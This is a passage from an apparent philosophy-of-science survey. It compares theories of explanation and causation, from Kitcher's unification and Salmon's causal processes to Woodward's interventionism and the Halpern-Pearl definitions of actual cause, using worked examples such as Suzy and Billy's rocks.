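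Kitcher anticipated the danger and ruled out any pattern that would yield every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. But patterns with some fixed wording, like this one, pass that test. He could still object that the filling instruction is artificial, but then he would be excluding the pattern by banning artificial predicates rather than by counting patterns.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem by counting what we have to assume. In their account, as Gijsbers describes it, each basic hypothesis reduces unification, and each observation we derive instead of assuming increases it. A hypothesis that accounts for only one observation reduces unification more than it increases it, and deriving a fact from itself adds nothing.

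James Woodward, a critic of Kitcher, doubts that such economy amounts to explanation. One of his examples is factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists apply to intelligence tests. Suppose that each test correlates with a single underlying factor, and that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with that factor. Two tests that correlate with the factor at 0.8 and 0.7 then correlate with each other at 0.56. For ten tests, ten such figures yield all 45 correlations between pairs, using the same pattern 45 times. This is an excellent summary, but it doesn't follow that a common factor produces the scores, and without some such claim it is doubtful that we have explained the correlations.

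The idea of economy has a more exact form in information theory. We can measure a description of some data D, using a hypothesis H, by its total length in bits:

total length = length of H + length of D, given H.

A hypothesis is worth having if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. Daniel Wilkenfeld applies this idea of compression to understanding. In his view, to understand something is to have a compact representation of it and be able to generate the information one needs from that representation. Someone who has memorised a long table of results therefore understands less than someone who can work them out from a short rule. Measuring length in bits also puts extra hypotheses and extra conclusions in the same unit, so they can be weighed against each other, which Kitcher had no way to do.

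But compression doesn't determine which facts explain which. Suppose we have the heights and shadows of a thousand flagpoles, all measured with the sun at 30 degrees. We can store the heights and a rule for calculating the shadows, or the shadows and a rule for calculating the heights. Either way, the file is about half as long as one that lists both.

The length of a description also depends on the language. If we invent a short word for Kitcher's long list of dispositions, the rule about shadows becomes short too. Mathematicians have proved that switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest possible description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be large compared with a small data set, so the problem of artificial predicates remains.

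### One best system

On Kitcher's account, a derivation explains only if it belongs to the best overall system of derivations, which he calls the explanatory store. We therefore cannot tell whether a derivation explains by examining it alone, and a discovery in an unrelated field could in principle disqualify it. Kitcher calls an explanation correct if it would remain in the store in the limit, as scientists go on revising their beliefs by rational rules. This is a demanding standard for everyday explanations such as "My knee hit the desk and that caused the inkwell to tip over", but Kitcher doesn't expect ordinary speakers to know the patterns of argument behind them. Speakers learn from their community which things depend on which, and the community's views come from earlier attempts to unify what people believed.

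He therefore holds that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". On this view, we regard the shadow as depending on the flagpole because that ordering belongs to the most unified picture. We don't first discover that flagpoles cause shadows and then reject the backward derivation.

David Lewis asked what happens if the world isn't unified but contains many unrelated causes. A scientist determined to find unity might then give neat derivations that miss the real causes. Kitcher replies that there are no causal truths independent of our search for order. He allows that the search might end with a great many patterns if the world is messy, but not that some cause might be missing from all of them. If an event had a one-off cause that fit none of these patterns, he would have to deny that it was a cause. Many people will find that harder to believe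 than the claim that unity is essential to explanation.

Salmon proposed that unification and the tracing of causal mechanisms are two complementary kinds of explanation. His example is a helium balloon that moves towards the front of an aircraft cabin as the plane accelerates for take-off. The causal explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air and raises the pressure at the back, and the balloon moves towards the thinner air in front because it is lighter than the air it displaces. The unifying explanation uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is physically equivalent to gravity. A helium balloon rises against gravity, so it also moves forward in an accelerating plane. Salmon regards both explanations as legitimate and thinks the choice between them often depends on the audience.

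Physicists have found correlations between distant particles that no local causal process can account for. He thinks quantum mechanics explains these correlations in the unifying sense, because it derives them from a few very general principles, but not in the causal sense. Salmon had earlier held that the theory does not explain them at all.

Kitcher could accept both explanations of the balloon, but not Salmon's view of causation. For Salmon, the world has a causal structure whether or not anyone can unify it, and if a few mechanisms underlie everything, we had to discover that. Someone who sides with Salmon can reject the backward derivation about Mars because the planet's position next year doesn't cause its position today, but they then need an account of causation that doesn't depend on unification.

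## Must an explanation name causes?

To say that the position of Mars next year doesn't cause its position today, Salmon needed an account of causation that didn't rely on unification. In a 1984 book, he proposed that causes act through physical processes, which carry influence from one place to another. A flying baseball is a causal process, but a moving shadow is only a pseudo-process, even though it also keeps its shape as it travels. Relativity theory requires a distinction like this. If someone swings a laser fast enough, the spot on a sufficiently distant wall can move faster than light without violating the theory, because the spot carries nothing from one part of the wall to the next.

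Salmon distinguished causal processes from pseudo-processes by asking whether a process can transmit a mark. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball without further help. If someone holds a red filter against a wall, a spot of light moving across the wall turns red as it passes the filter and then loses the colour. He also defined a causal interaction, in which two processes meet and both are changed in lasting ways that they would not otherwise have been. Two cars that dent each other interact in this sense, but two crossing beams of light do not, since each continues unchanged. On this account, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it, or those that make it up.

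Marks turned out to be an unreliable test. *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (Hitchcock 1995) quotes an example of Kitcher's in which a vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow. Someone throws an object that lands on the edge of the shadow and slides along at the same speed. The shadow keeps a bulge after this single contact, so it passes the test. Sound waves seem to fail it. The test concerns what a process does when nothing else interferes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* points out that a sound wave doesn't exist without constant interactions in its medium.

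Phil Dowe proposed a different test in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992), based on conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose totals stay the same in any closed system. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and two processes interact when they exchange some of it. Shadows have shape and speed but no energy or charge, so they aren't causal processes. In *Causality and Explanation* (1997), Salmon replaced marks with a version of this account. He had wanted to define causation without counterfactuals, but the definition of a mark depends on what an unmarked process would have done.

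The spot of light was still a problem, because the series of lit patches of wall could be treated as a single moving object that always has energy. Dowe (1995), in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*, denied that such a series is an object. Salmon thought this relied on an unexplained notion of what it is to be the same object over time. He instead required a causal process to keep a fixed amount of a conserved quantity without outside supply. The patches don't meet this requirement because the lamp keeps supplying them with energy.

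Neither version gives causation a direction. Salmon says the direction must come from something else, perhaps the increase of entropy. The path of Mars is a causal process whichever way we follow it, so the account doesn't by itself rule out the backward derivation.

### Chalk and momentum

Hitchcock found a more damaging gap. A pool player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, which strikes the eight ball and sends it into a corner pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and a blue spot. Both last until the collision, so both are marks, and either is enough to show that the rolling ball is a causal process. But only the momentum explains why the eight ball went in, so someone could trace every process and interaction from the cue to the pocket without saying which property mattered.

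Appealing to conserved quantities doesn't solve the problem. The moving ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, but Hitchcock counts only its linear momentum as relevant to where the eight ball ended up. The man who takes birth control pills is again a problem, since the pills dissolve and enter his blood through genuine causal processes.

Salmon accepted the criticism and now required statistical relevance as well as a connecting process. He had long since given up on statistics alone, and one of his examples shows what the process adds. A businesswoman usually takes the eight o'clock bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. When she takes the seven o'clock bus, she meets a colleague from another site and finds freshly brewed coffee. The early bus raises the probability of fresh coffee, but no process runs from the bus to the coffee pot. Her secretary arranged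 the meeting by telephone the day before, which explains both the early bus and the fresh coffee. In the blue spot case, there is a process but no statistical relevance, because balls with blue spots go in no more often than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combining the two requirements may not always work, because rival causal claims may imply the same statistics and differ in ways that Salmon's processes can't capture.

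Dowe tried to stay within physics by proposing that two facts are causally connected only if an unbroken series of changes in conserved quantities links them. Suppose a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and then hits another ball. No interaction links the first ball's charge to its momentum, so the proposal correctly treats the charging as irrelevant to the collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that to get the same answer for the chalk, we would first have to describe the chalking in terms of conserved quantities. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for pregnancy, and harder still for inflation.

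### Any information about the causes

Lewis defines causation by how events depend on one another and does not require a physical connection. One event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or, where chance is involved, would have been much less probable. An event's causes are all the events it depends on, directly or through a chain of such dependence. On this view, the blue spot is not a cause of the winning shot, because the ball would have gone in without it.

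His main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and he means this to hold even if this analysis of causation is wrong. Naming a cause is only one way to give such information. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, we may answer that it was a coincidence, meaning that the recent causal history includes no plot. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" gives a little information, since this rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and that the merchants secretly give a real sedative to everyone who takes it.

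This may make explanation too easy. The birth of the driver's grandmother is part of the causal history of Lewis's car crash, so anyone who mentions it has given some explanatory information. Lewis agrees, but adds that such information varies in worth and that there is no point in debating how bad an explanation can be before it stops being one. Like any other information, it can be false, too weak, stale, badly organised or not what the listener wanted. He can therefore say that the grandmother is a bad answer because hardly anyone who asks about a crash wants to know about her. This will not satisfy critics who think that she is irrelevant to the crash, whatever anyone wants to know.

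Lewis also denies that a good explanation must show the causes to be simple, familiar or few in kind; it should do so only if they are.

He extends the thesis to kinds of events. To explain why struck matches light, we describe what the histories of such events have in common: friction, small hot spots, a compound that releases oxygen as it decomposes, and burning fed by the extra oxygen. Meteorologists can do the same for storms without knowing any exact law about them.

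### Parts and what they do

Biologists often explain in this way, and since the 1990s philosophers known as the new mechanists have based an account of explanation on this practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) lists a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver among the works that started the movement. For them, a mechanism consists of entities that engage in activities, such as pushing or attracting, and are organised so that together they produce some effect. Laws play a small part in the account because the life sciences have few of them.

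The action potential, the pulse from Craver's classroom example, shows how this works. A resting neuron is electrically negative inside, with more sodium ions outside its membrane and more potassium ions inside. Some channels in the membrane let sodium through and others let potassium through.

1. A stimulus makes the inside slightly less negative, and some sodium channels open.
2. Sodium ions rush in. This makes the inside less negative still, which opens more sodium channels, and the voltage shoots up.
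3. After about a millisecond the sodium channels close, while the slower potassium channels open.
4. Potassium ions flow out, and the inside becomes negative again.

The timing matters as much as the parts. If both kinds of channel opened at the same speed, the two flows would tend to cancel out.

Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a biological mechanism is mutual manipulability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, scientists may count a part as a component if they can change the whole by intervening on the part and change the part by intervening on the whole. Sodium channels pass this test, because blocking them with pufferfish poison stops the neuron's electrical pulse, and making the neuron fire opens them. Blood flow in the brain seems to pass too, since it increases when someone performs a mental task, and cutting it off stops the performance. Yet the encyclopedia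 uses the increase as an example of something that may accompany the task without explaining it. A mechanist can reply that cutting off the blood disables everything in the region and so is not evidence about this task in particular, but then the test needs a rule about which interventions are too crude.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object that the test is incoherent. An intervention is supposed to change one thing and affect others only through it. But the neuron's firing consists partly of its channels opening, so changing the firing already involves changing the channels. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the test in 2021. Roughly, the experimenter now acts on whatever sets off the mechanism, for example by injecting a current, and a component is something that lies causally between this input and the pulse.

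Mechanists also disagree about what it means for a mechanism's parts to act on one another. Machamer, Darden and Craver treated activities such as pushing and attracting as basic and offered no general theory of them. Glennan holds that one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he must then say what a mechanism is without mentioning causes.

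### Leaving things out

Michael Strevens gives the most direct answer to the chalk problem in *Depth* (2008), which he summarises in Strevens (2011). He relies on physics to determine what influences what, then asks which of those influences belong in an explanation.

We start with a derivation of the effect whose steps follow the physical influences that led to it. This already excludes the derivation of the flagpole's height from its shadow. We then remove every premise that the derivation can do without, and weaken the others as far as we can while the effect still follows. For the winning shot, we might start with these premises:

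1. The cue ball is moving towards the eight ball with a momentum of exactly 0.51 kg m/s.
2. The cue ball has a blue spot.
3. The eight ball is at rest on the line from the cue ball to the pocket.
4. Collisions conserve momentum.

We can remove the premise about the spot, because it still follows that the eight ball goes in. That doesn't follow without the premise about momentum, so we keep that premise but weaken it, stating only that the momentum lay within the range that would carry the eight ball to the pocket. The derivation has to start from physics, and the physical law about momentum doesn't refer to spots. We therefore can't keep the spot in the explanation by citing a "law" that collisions between balls with blue spots conserve momentum, the way the law about hexed salt kept the hex.

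A factor makes a difference, in this sense, if the remaining premises no longer guarantee the effect without it, even if the effect would have happened anyway. When Alice went to both sunny Rome and a tanning salon, either visit alone would have tanned her. But a derivation of her tan from Rome and the sun fails if we delete either premise, and a derivation from the salon fails if we delete the salon. So this method can count Rome, the sun and the salon as causes, although none of them passes the but-for test.

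Weakening a premise can go too far. "A rock hit the window" could become "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window", and the breakage would still follow. Strevens prevents this by requiring that the processes a premise covers be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether physics provides an objective measure of closeness. It also notes that some philosophers deny that fundamental physics describes causes. If they are right, the procedure has no causes to start from.

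The requirement also seems too strict for ecology. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, and they apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies. These pairs have little in common physically, so by Strevens's standard the equations are not a deep explanation on their own. He allows them to explain within a framework that assumes predators catch prey without specifying how, but he thinks adding the physical details would in principle deepen the explanation. Potochnik (2011), in *Explanation and Understanding*, argues that the frameworks themselves improve explanations, and that this is why scientists use them so much.

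Strevens uses the same procedure to account for explanations that contain falsehoods. The standard explanation of Boyle's law (at a fixed temperature, pressure times volume stays constant) falsely assumes that molecules are infinitely small, never collide with one another and exert no long-range forces. But collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys the law, so the false assumption about them doesn't distort anything that belongs in the explanation. Strevens thinks it can even help, because readers who might have expected collisions to matter learn that they don't.

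The benefit doesn't require a falsehood, since a textbook could state that collisions are irrelevant. An idealisation that is harmless when explaining one fact may also ruin the explanation of another. Air molecules move at hundreds of metres per second, yet a smell spreads slowly through still air because the molecules keep colliding. Anyone who assumed that they never collide could not explain this.

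### The plant that nobody watered

Suppose a plant dies because nobody watered it. If causation requires a physical process from cause to effect, the failure to water the plant can't be a cause, because no process runs from an absence to the plant. Dowe accepts this and calls the relation quasi-causation. On his definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the failure to water the plant quasi-caused its death because the plant died from an actual process, drying out, and watering would have prevented the death by interacting with that process.

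Jonathan Schaffer objects that the definition depends on what would have happened if someone had watered the plant, while Dowe's theory covers only causation in the actual world. He also objects that Dowe grants that quasi-causes play the same role as causes in explanation, inference and decision-making. Schaffer concludes that the relation that plays this role has the better claim to be called causation.

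The action potential makes the second objection hard to dismiss. When a sodium channel opens, it stops blocking sodium ions, and differences in concentration and voltage, not the channel, push them into the cell. By Dowe's standard, the opening seems to be only a quasi-cause of the inflow, even though it is central to the explanation.

Counting absences as genuine causes yields too many causes. When a plant dies for lack of water, it would have survived if the gardener had watered it, but also if the postman or anyone else had. We blame the gardener because watering it was her job. This suggests that norms affect which absences people cite as causes, and Strevens's theory includes an account of such effects.

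Lewis thinks absences can be causes, but his thesis about explanation doesn't depend on this. "Nobody watered it" gives negative information about the causal history of the death, namely that it contains no watering. Someone who agrees with Dowe about causation can therefore still accept the explanation. But the history contains no watering by the postman either, so the thesis doesn't explain why the gardener's failure to water it is a better answer than the postman's.

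### How much detail?

The original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the action potential gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecular mechanism responsible. Craver therefore regards it as a sketch of a mechanism and not a fully satisfactory explanation. A clinical trial that shows only that a drug works describes no mechanism at all. Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that extra detail never spoils an explanation and at worst explains too much. In his view, the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases of the disease, whereas smoking makes a difference to most or all of them. This is a good reply if we want to explain why smokers in general get lung cancer, but the particular carcinogen may well be the better explanation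 of one patient's tumour.

Mechanists can't ask for every detail that makes some difference, because tiny variations in the forces between atoms make some difference to almost everything. Craver and David Kaplan proposed norms in 2020 for deciding when a mechanistic explanation is complete. Strevens's procedure gives the simpler answer that completeness depends on the explanandum. The rock's exact speed is irrelevant to why the window broke, but relevant to why it broke into these particular pieces. A biologist or economist may explain a system's state by showing that it would have reached that state from any starting point. Strevens counts this as a causal explanation that rightly omits the path, since the path made no difference.

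Lewis holds that, other things being equal, more correct information about the causes is always better, though he admits that it can be more than a listener can handle. But even a complete account of the actual causes can leave out something relevant. Suppose a mole of gas expands into a larger container and settles at a lower pressure, and someone traces the path of each of its roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this account would still leave out the fact that a huge number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. It would also leave out what the pressure would have been if the container had been twice as large.

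## Must an explanation say what would have been different?

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward argued that to explain something is to give information that answers questions about how it would have differed if other things had been different. For example, Boyle's law implies that if a gas's container had been twice as large, the gas would have settled at half the pressure, provided its temperature stayed the same.

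According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explanation of this kind contains a generalisation and a statement of the circumstances, which together entail the explanandum. Hempel asked for that much. Woodward adds that the generalisation must correctly tell us how the explanandum would change if someone changed the circumstances, and he doesn't require it to be a law of nature. Take a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. At a distance r from the wire,

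field strength = λ ÷ (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per metre and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists can derive this from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, together with the shape of the wire and the way the charge is spread. Doubling the charge would double the field, and the same method tells us what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet.

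Such answers also show which facts are relevant. Repainting the wire would not change the field, so its colour doesn't belong in the explanation. Likewise, the hexed salt would have dissolved without the hex, and the man would not have become pregnant even without the pills.

### Pushing the needle

Many ways of changing one thing also change others, so Woodward has to say which changes count. Suppose we want to know whether a drop in a barometer's reading causes storms, and someone pushes the needle down by hand. The push is an intervention on the reading, with respect to the storm, if it meets four conditions:

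1. The push causes the reading to change.
2. While it lasts, the push alone fixes the reading, so the air pressure no longer moves the needle.
3. If the push affects the storm at all, it does so only by way of the reading.
4. The push is statistically independent of any other cause of the storm that acts by a route that bypasses the reading.

Lowering the air pressure would also bring the needle down, but it violates the third condition because the pressure affects the weather directly. Someone who pushes the needle only when dark clouds gather violates the fourth condition. A randomised experiment is the standard way to meet all four conditions.

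Woodward holds that one variable causes another if and only if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or at least its probability. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the probability of a storm, so the reading neither causes nor explains the storm. Like Salmon, Woodward can't get this result from statistics alone. He says what the causal claim means, but we still need an experiment or background knowledge to find out whether it is true.

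The flagpole example works the same way. If we cut two metres off the 10-metre pole while the sun stays at 30 degrees, the shadow shrinks from 17.3 metres to 13.9, as the equation predicts. If we instead shine a lamp on the far end of the original shadow, so that only 12 metres of ground stay dark, solving the equation for the pole's height gives 6.9 metres, but the pole is still 10 metres high. The height therefore explains the length of the shadow, and not the reverse.

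Woodward can also give a direction to the derivations about Mars that caused trouble for Kitcher. If something knocked Mars off course today, its position next year would be different, but a knock next year would not change its position today. Nobody can knock Mars off course, so the intervention must be possible in some weaker sense, and philosophers disagree about which. A knock from outside would also mean that the solar system was no longer the closed system in Barnes's objection. Woodward gets the direction from how the system would respond to a disturbance, which the equations for the undisturbed system don't describe.

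### How far a generalisation holds

A generalisation is invariant under an intervention if it remains true after the intervention. According to Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far we stretch it. If a spring pulls back with 10 newtons when we stretch it by 5 centimetres, it will pull back with 20 when we stretch it by 10. The law no longer holds if we stretch the spring so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of masses and distances, but it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

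Woodward thinks both can explain, because each holds under some interventions. We tend to call a generalisation a "law" only if it holds over a very wide range and allows precise predictions. This suggests a middle position between Hempel and Scriven on the spilt ink. "My knee hit the desk" needs some generalisation about knocks and inkwells, but a rough one is enough, as long as it correctly implies that the ink would not have spilt without the knock.

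Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, who raised the problem of the chalked cue, used invariance in 2003 to measure how deep an explanation is. One explanation of a fact is deeper than another if its generalisation holds over a wider range of changes, and so answers more questions about what that fact depends on. According to Galileo's law, a body dropped near the ground reaches a speed of

v = gt

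after t seconds, where g is about 9.8 metres per second per second. Newton's theory derives g from the mass M of the earth and the distance r from its centre:

g = GM ÷ r²,

where G is a constant. So at twice the distance from the earth's centre a falling body would gain speed only a quarter as fast, and it would gain speed twice as fast if the earth had twice its mass and the same size. Galileo's law answers neither question. The comparison is easy here because Newton's range includes Galileo's. When two ranges merely overlap, someone has to judge which questions matter more.

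Depth in this sense is different from scope, the number of systems a generalisation covers. The conjunction of Galileo's law and Boyle's law has more scope than either alone, but it doesn't explain the pressure of a gas any more deeply than Boyle's law does, because it adds no information about what the pressure depends on. Hempel and Oppenheim had been unable to say in general what was wrong with such conjunctions.

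Suppose biologists explain how a neural circuit behaves in one kind of animal, and later find the same circuit in many others. More controversially, Woodward denies that this discovery improves their explanation of the original circuit. Kitcher would count it as a gain, since one pattern of derivation now yields more conclusions. Woodward seems right about the original circuit, because the discovery reveals nothing new that its behaviour depends on. But the discovery might help to explain a different fact, such as why all these animals behave alike.

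Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that if an explanation is deeper when it answers more questions, the most detailed explanation is always the deepest. With a theory of the individual molecules in a gas, we can work out how the pressure would respond to many changes that Boyle's law doesn't cover. Woodward has since discussed cases in which coarse variables screen off finer ones. For example, once we know a gas's temperature and volume, further facts about its molecules make almost no difference to its pressure. This is a good reason to let scientists leave out the molecules, but it doesn't show that leaving them out makes an explanation deeper.

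### Suzy and Billy

A general causal claim doesn't settle what caused a particular event. Smoking causes lung cancer, but David's cancer last year may have had another cause, even though he had smoked heavily for thirty years. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) uses a similar example to distinguish general causal claims from claims about actual causes, the events that helped bring about a particular effect.

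On the simplest counterfactual analysis, an event is an actual cause if and only if it passes the but-for test, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it plainly caused the breakage and Billy's did not.

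Lewis's 1973 analysis also counts an event as a cause if a chain of dependence links it to the effect. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther (2025) compare two cases in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* ("epochetic" refers to suspending judgement). Suppose first that Suzy's rock had knocked Billy's off course in mid-flight. Without her throw, her rock would not have hit the bottle. And if her rock had not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived, because Billy's rock had already been knocked off course. Lewis's analysis therefore correctly counts her throw as a cause. But when her rock only arrives first, the second link fails, because Billy's rock would have hit the bottle if hers had not.

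Chains of dependence can also make Lewis's analysis count too many events as causes. Suppose a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and is unhurt. She would not have ducked if the boulder had not come loose, and she would have been hurt if she had not ducked. By Lewis's analysis, the boulder's coming loose was therefore a cause of her staying unhurt, which is hard to believe.

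If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, neither throw is a cause on the 1973 analysis. Lewis thought common sense had no firm view of such cases, so whichever theory did best on other cases could settle them. Woodward guessed that Lewis was wrong about common sense. On Lewis's later theories, both throws are causes, but so is Billy's throw when his rock arrives too late.

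### A definition with causal models

Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the idea that effects depend on their causes but allowed us to test for the dependence in altered circumstances. Their definition applies to a causal model together with the actual values of its variables. A candidate cause consists of one or more variables having certain values, and it is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets the following conditions:

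- Actuality: the candidate and the outcome both occurred.
- Dependence: we can divide the model's variables into process variables, which include the candidate, and side variables. If we change the candidate and give the side variables suitable values, which may differ from their actual ones, the outcome does not occur.
- Sufficiency: if we leave the candidate as it was, the outcome still occurs when we give all or only some of the side variables those new values, even if we also fix any of the process variables at their actual values.
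- Minimality: no smaller part of the candidate meets the other conditions.

In Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, dependence and sufficiency are two halves of one clause. A minimality condition prevents "he dropped a match and sneezed" from counting as a cause of a fire. In the final version, they also let the modeler exclude combinations of values too far-fetched to consider.

To apply this to the bottle, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, let SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle while it is intact, and let BS be 1 if it shatters. The equations are

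SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH.

Both children throw, so SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. To test Suzy's throw, we set BT to 0. The bottle then shatters if and only if she throws, so her throw meets the dependence condition. It also meets the sufficiency condition. To test Billy's throw, we set ST to 0, and the bottle shatters only if he throws. But under the sufficiency condition, we can also fix BH at its actual value, 0. The bottle then stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause.

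In the 2015 version, Halpern allows us to hold other variables only at their actual values. The dependence condition now says that changing the candidate prevents the outcome when some set of variables is frozen in this way. Actuality and minimality stay the same, and sufficiency is no longer a separate condition because it follows from the others. If we freeze BH at 0 and set ST to 0, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever variables we freeze at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

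Andreas and Günther object to tests of this kind because they ask us to suppose that Suzy didn't throw and that Billy's perfectly aimed rock still missed. A defender can answer that interventions are meant to override equations, and that someone might have caught Billy's rock. But the same freedom lets us suppose that the boulder never came loose and yet was rolling towards the hiker, who had no warning and didn't duck. She would have been hurt, so by this test the boulder's coming loose is again a cause of her escape. Halpern concedes that the definition alone arguably gives the wrong answer in cases with this structure, and he supplements it with a ranking of how normal different situations are.

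### Alice's tan again

Both versions of the definition can handle the case that defeated the but-for test, in which Alice went to sunny Rome and also to a tanning salon. A, B and C are all 1, and

E = (A and B) or C.

In the 2005 version, we can test whether the trip is a cause by setting C to 0. Alice is then tanned if she goes to Rome and pale if she doesn't, so the trip is a cause. The sun is a cause for the same reason. To test the salon, we set A to 0, and her tan then depends on the salon.

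In the 2015 version we may not set C to 0 when testing the trip alone, because Alice did go to the salon. But we can test the trip and the salon as a single candidate, setting both to 0. E becomes (0 and 1) or 0, which is 0. Neither change alone would have made E 0, so the pair meets the minimality condition. The sun and the salon form another such pair. The trip and the sun do not, because Alice would still have gone to the salon, and E would still be 1.

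| Test | What we may do to the other variables | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Leave them to follow their equations | Nothing is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Set them to actual or non-actual values, if the sufficiency condition allows | Rome, the sun and the salon are each a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Freeze them at their actual values | "Rome and the salon" and "the sun and the salon" are causes, and each factor is only part of one |

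These pairs are the smallest sets of facts that would have had to be different for Alice to stay pale, whether or not those facts worked together. Rome therefore forms a cause with the salon, which had nothing to do with the trip, and not with the sun, which tanned her there. Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the 2015 sense. He also sees it as an advantage that the 2015 definition distinguishes a fire that needed both lightning and a match from one that either could have started. In the 2005 version, the lightning and the match are each a cause in both cases. Halpern and Pearl had believed that every cause under that version would be a single factor, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that they were wrong.

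The words "or only some" in the 2005 sufficiency condition matter when Rome was rainy and Alice got her tan at the salon. Under the 2001 definition, which lacked them, we could imagine a sunny Rome and no salon. Her tan would then depend on the trip, so the trip wrongly counted as a cause. Under the 2005 definition, we must also check what happens if we take away the salon and leave the rain. Alice is then pale even in Rome, so the trip is not a cause. Halpern gives a story with the same equation, in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second doesn't fire, and a third shoots the prisoner dead, so loading the unfired gun did not cause the death.

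This leaves open whether Alice's "because I was in Rome" requires the trip to be a whole cause or only part of one. The answer depends on what causal "because" means. Halpern and Pearl also define explanation separately from causation, and their definition of explanation depends on what the listener knows.

### Forgetting what happened

*Difference-Making Causation* (Andreas and Günther 2021) proposes a rival definition, meant to count Suzy's throw as a cause but not the flip of a railway switch that merely sends a train along one of two tracks to the same place. We keep the equations but set aside facts until those that remain leave open whether the candidate cause and the effect occurred. The candidate is a cause if setting it to false then implies that the effect is false too.

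In the bottle example, we remember only that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. This leaves three possibilities: both children threw, only Suzy did, or neither did. (If only Billy had thrown, his rock would have hit.) Setting Suzy's throw to false leaves only the last possibility, in which the bottle is whole. Her throw therefore caused the bottle to break.

Beckers (2025), in *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, pointed out that Billy doesn't throw in that last possibility either. Before we set Suzy's throw to false, it was open whether Billy threw, and afterwards it follows that he didn't. By the same definition, Suzy's throw therefore caused Billy's throw, although the two were independent. The definition gives this wrong result because it lets us reason backwards from the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. This treats setting a variable as if it were learning its value, which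 is how Bob inferred a visit to the salon from Alice's tan.

The obvious repair is to require that when we set a variable, we also forget the facts about anything downstream of it. We would then forget that Billy's rock did not hit, so we could no longer infer that he didn't throw. But we could no longer infer that the bottle was whole either, so Suzy's throw would not count as a cause of the breakage.

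Beckers also argues that no stricter rule about what we must leave open will help. Suppose a lamp is on only when two independent switches are in the same position, and both are up. If we remember only that the lamp is on, the switches are either both up or both down, so setting one to down implies that the other is down. A cause and an effect that always occur together leave the same two possibilities, so a rule based only on which combinations of the two events remain open can't distinguish them from the independent switches. Beckers concludes that the definition can't be repaired, and adds that a 2007 definition by the philosopher Ned Hall already gave the desired results for Suzy and the railway switch.

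Andreas and Günther have since developed another theory, factual difference-making. Roughly, one event causes another if adding the first to a model that leaves both open guarantees the second. The theory also drops the equations for the facts we remember, so we can no longer infer from "Billy's rock did not hit" that he didn't throw, and the counterexample disappears. Andreas and Günther suggest that perhaps we should stop thinking of causes as counterfactual difference-makers. But *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory* (Ackermans 2025) proves that the theory can be restated in partly counterfactual terms with all its verdicts unchanged. The theory's success with examples is therefore not evidence against counterfactual theories in general. Ackermans adds that people reason about counterfactuals easily but find it hard to imagine events that neither occur nor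 fail to occur.

### Causes in, causes out

Woodward's conditions on interventions use causal terms. The push on the needle must cause the reading to change, and it must not affect the storm by another route. Critics therefore object that he explains causation in terms of causation. Woodward accepts that he hasn't reduced causation to anything else, but denies that his account is viciously circular. To test whether the reading causes storms, we need to know how the push affects the needle and what else causes storms, but we don't need to know already whether the reading does.

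Halpern and Pearl also deny trying to reduce causation to something non-causal. They start from general causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and use it to work out what started a particular fire. This is a good defence of their definition of actual causes, but it leaves the general causal knowledge unanalysed.

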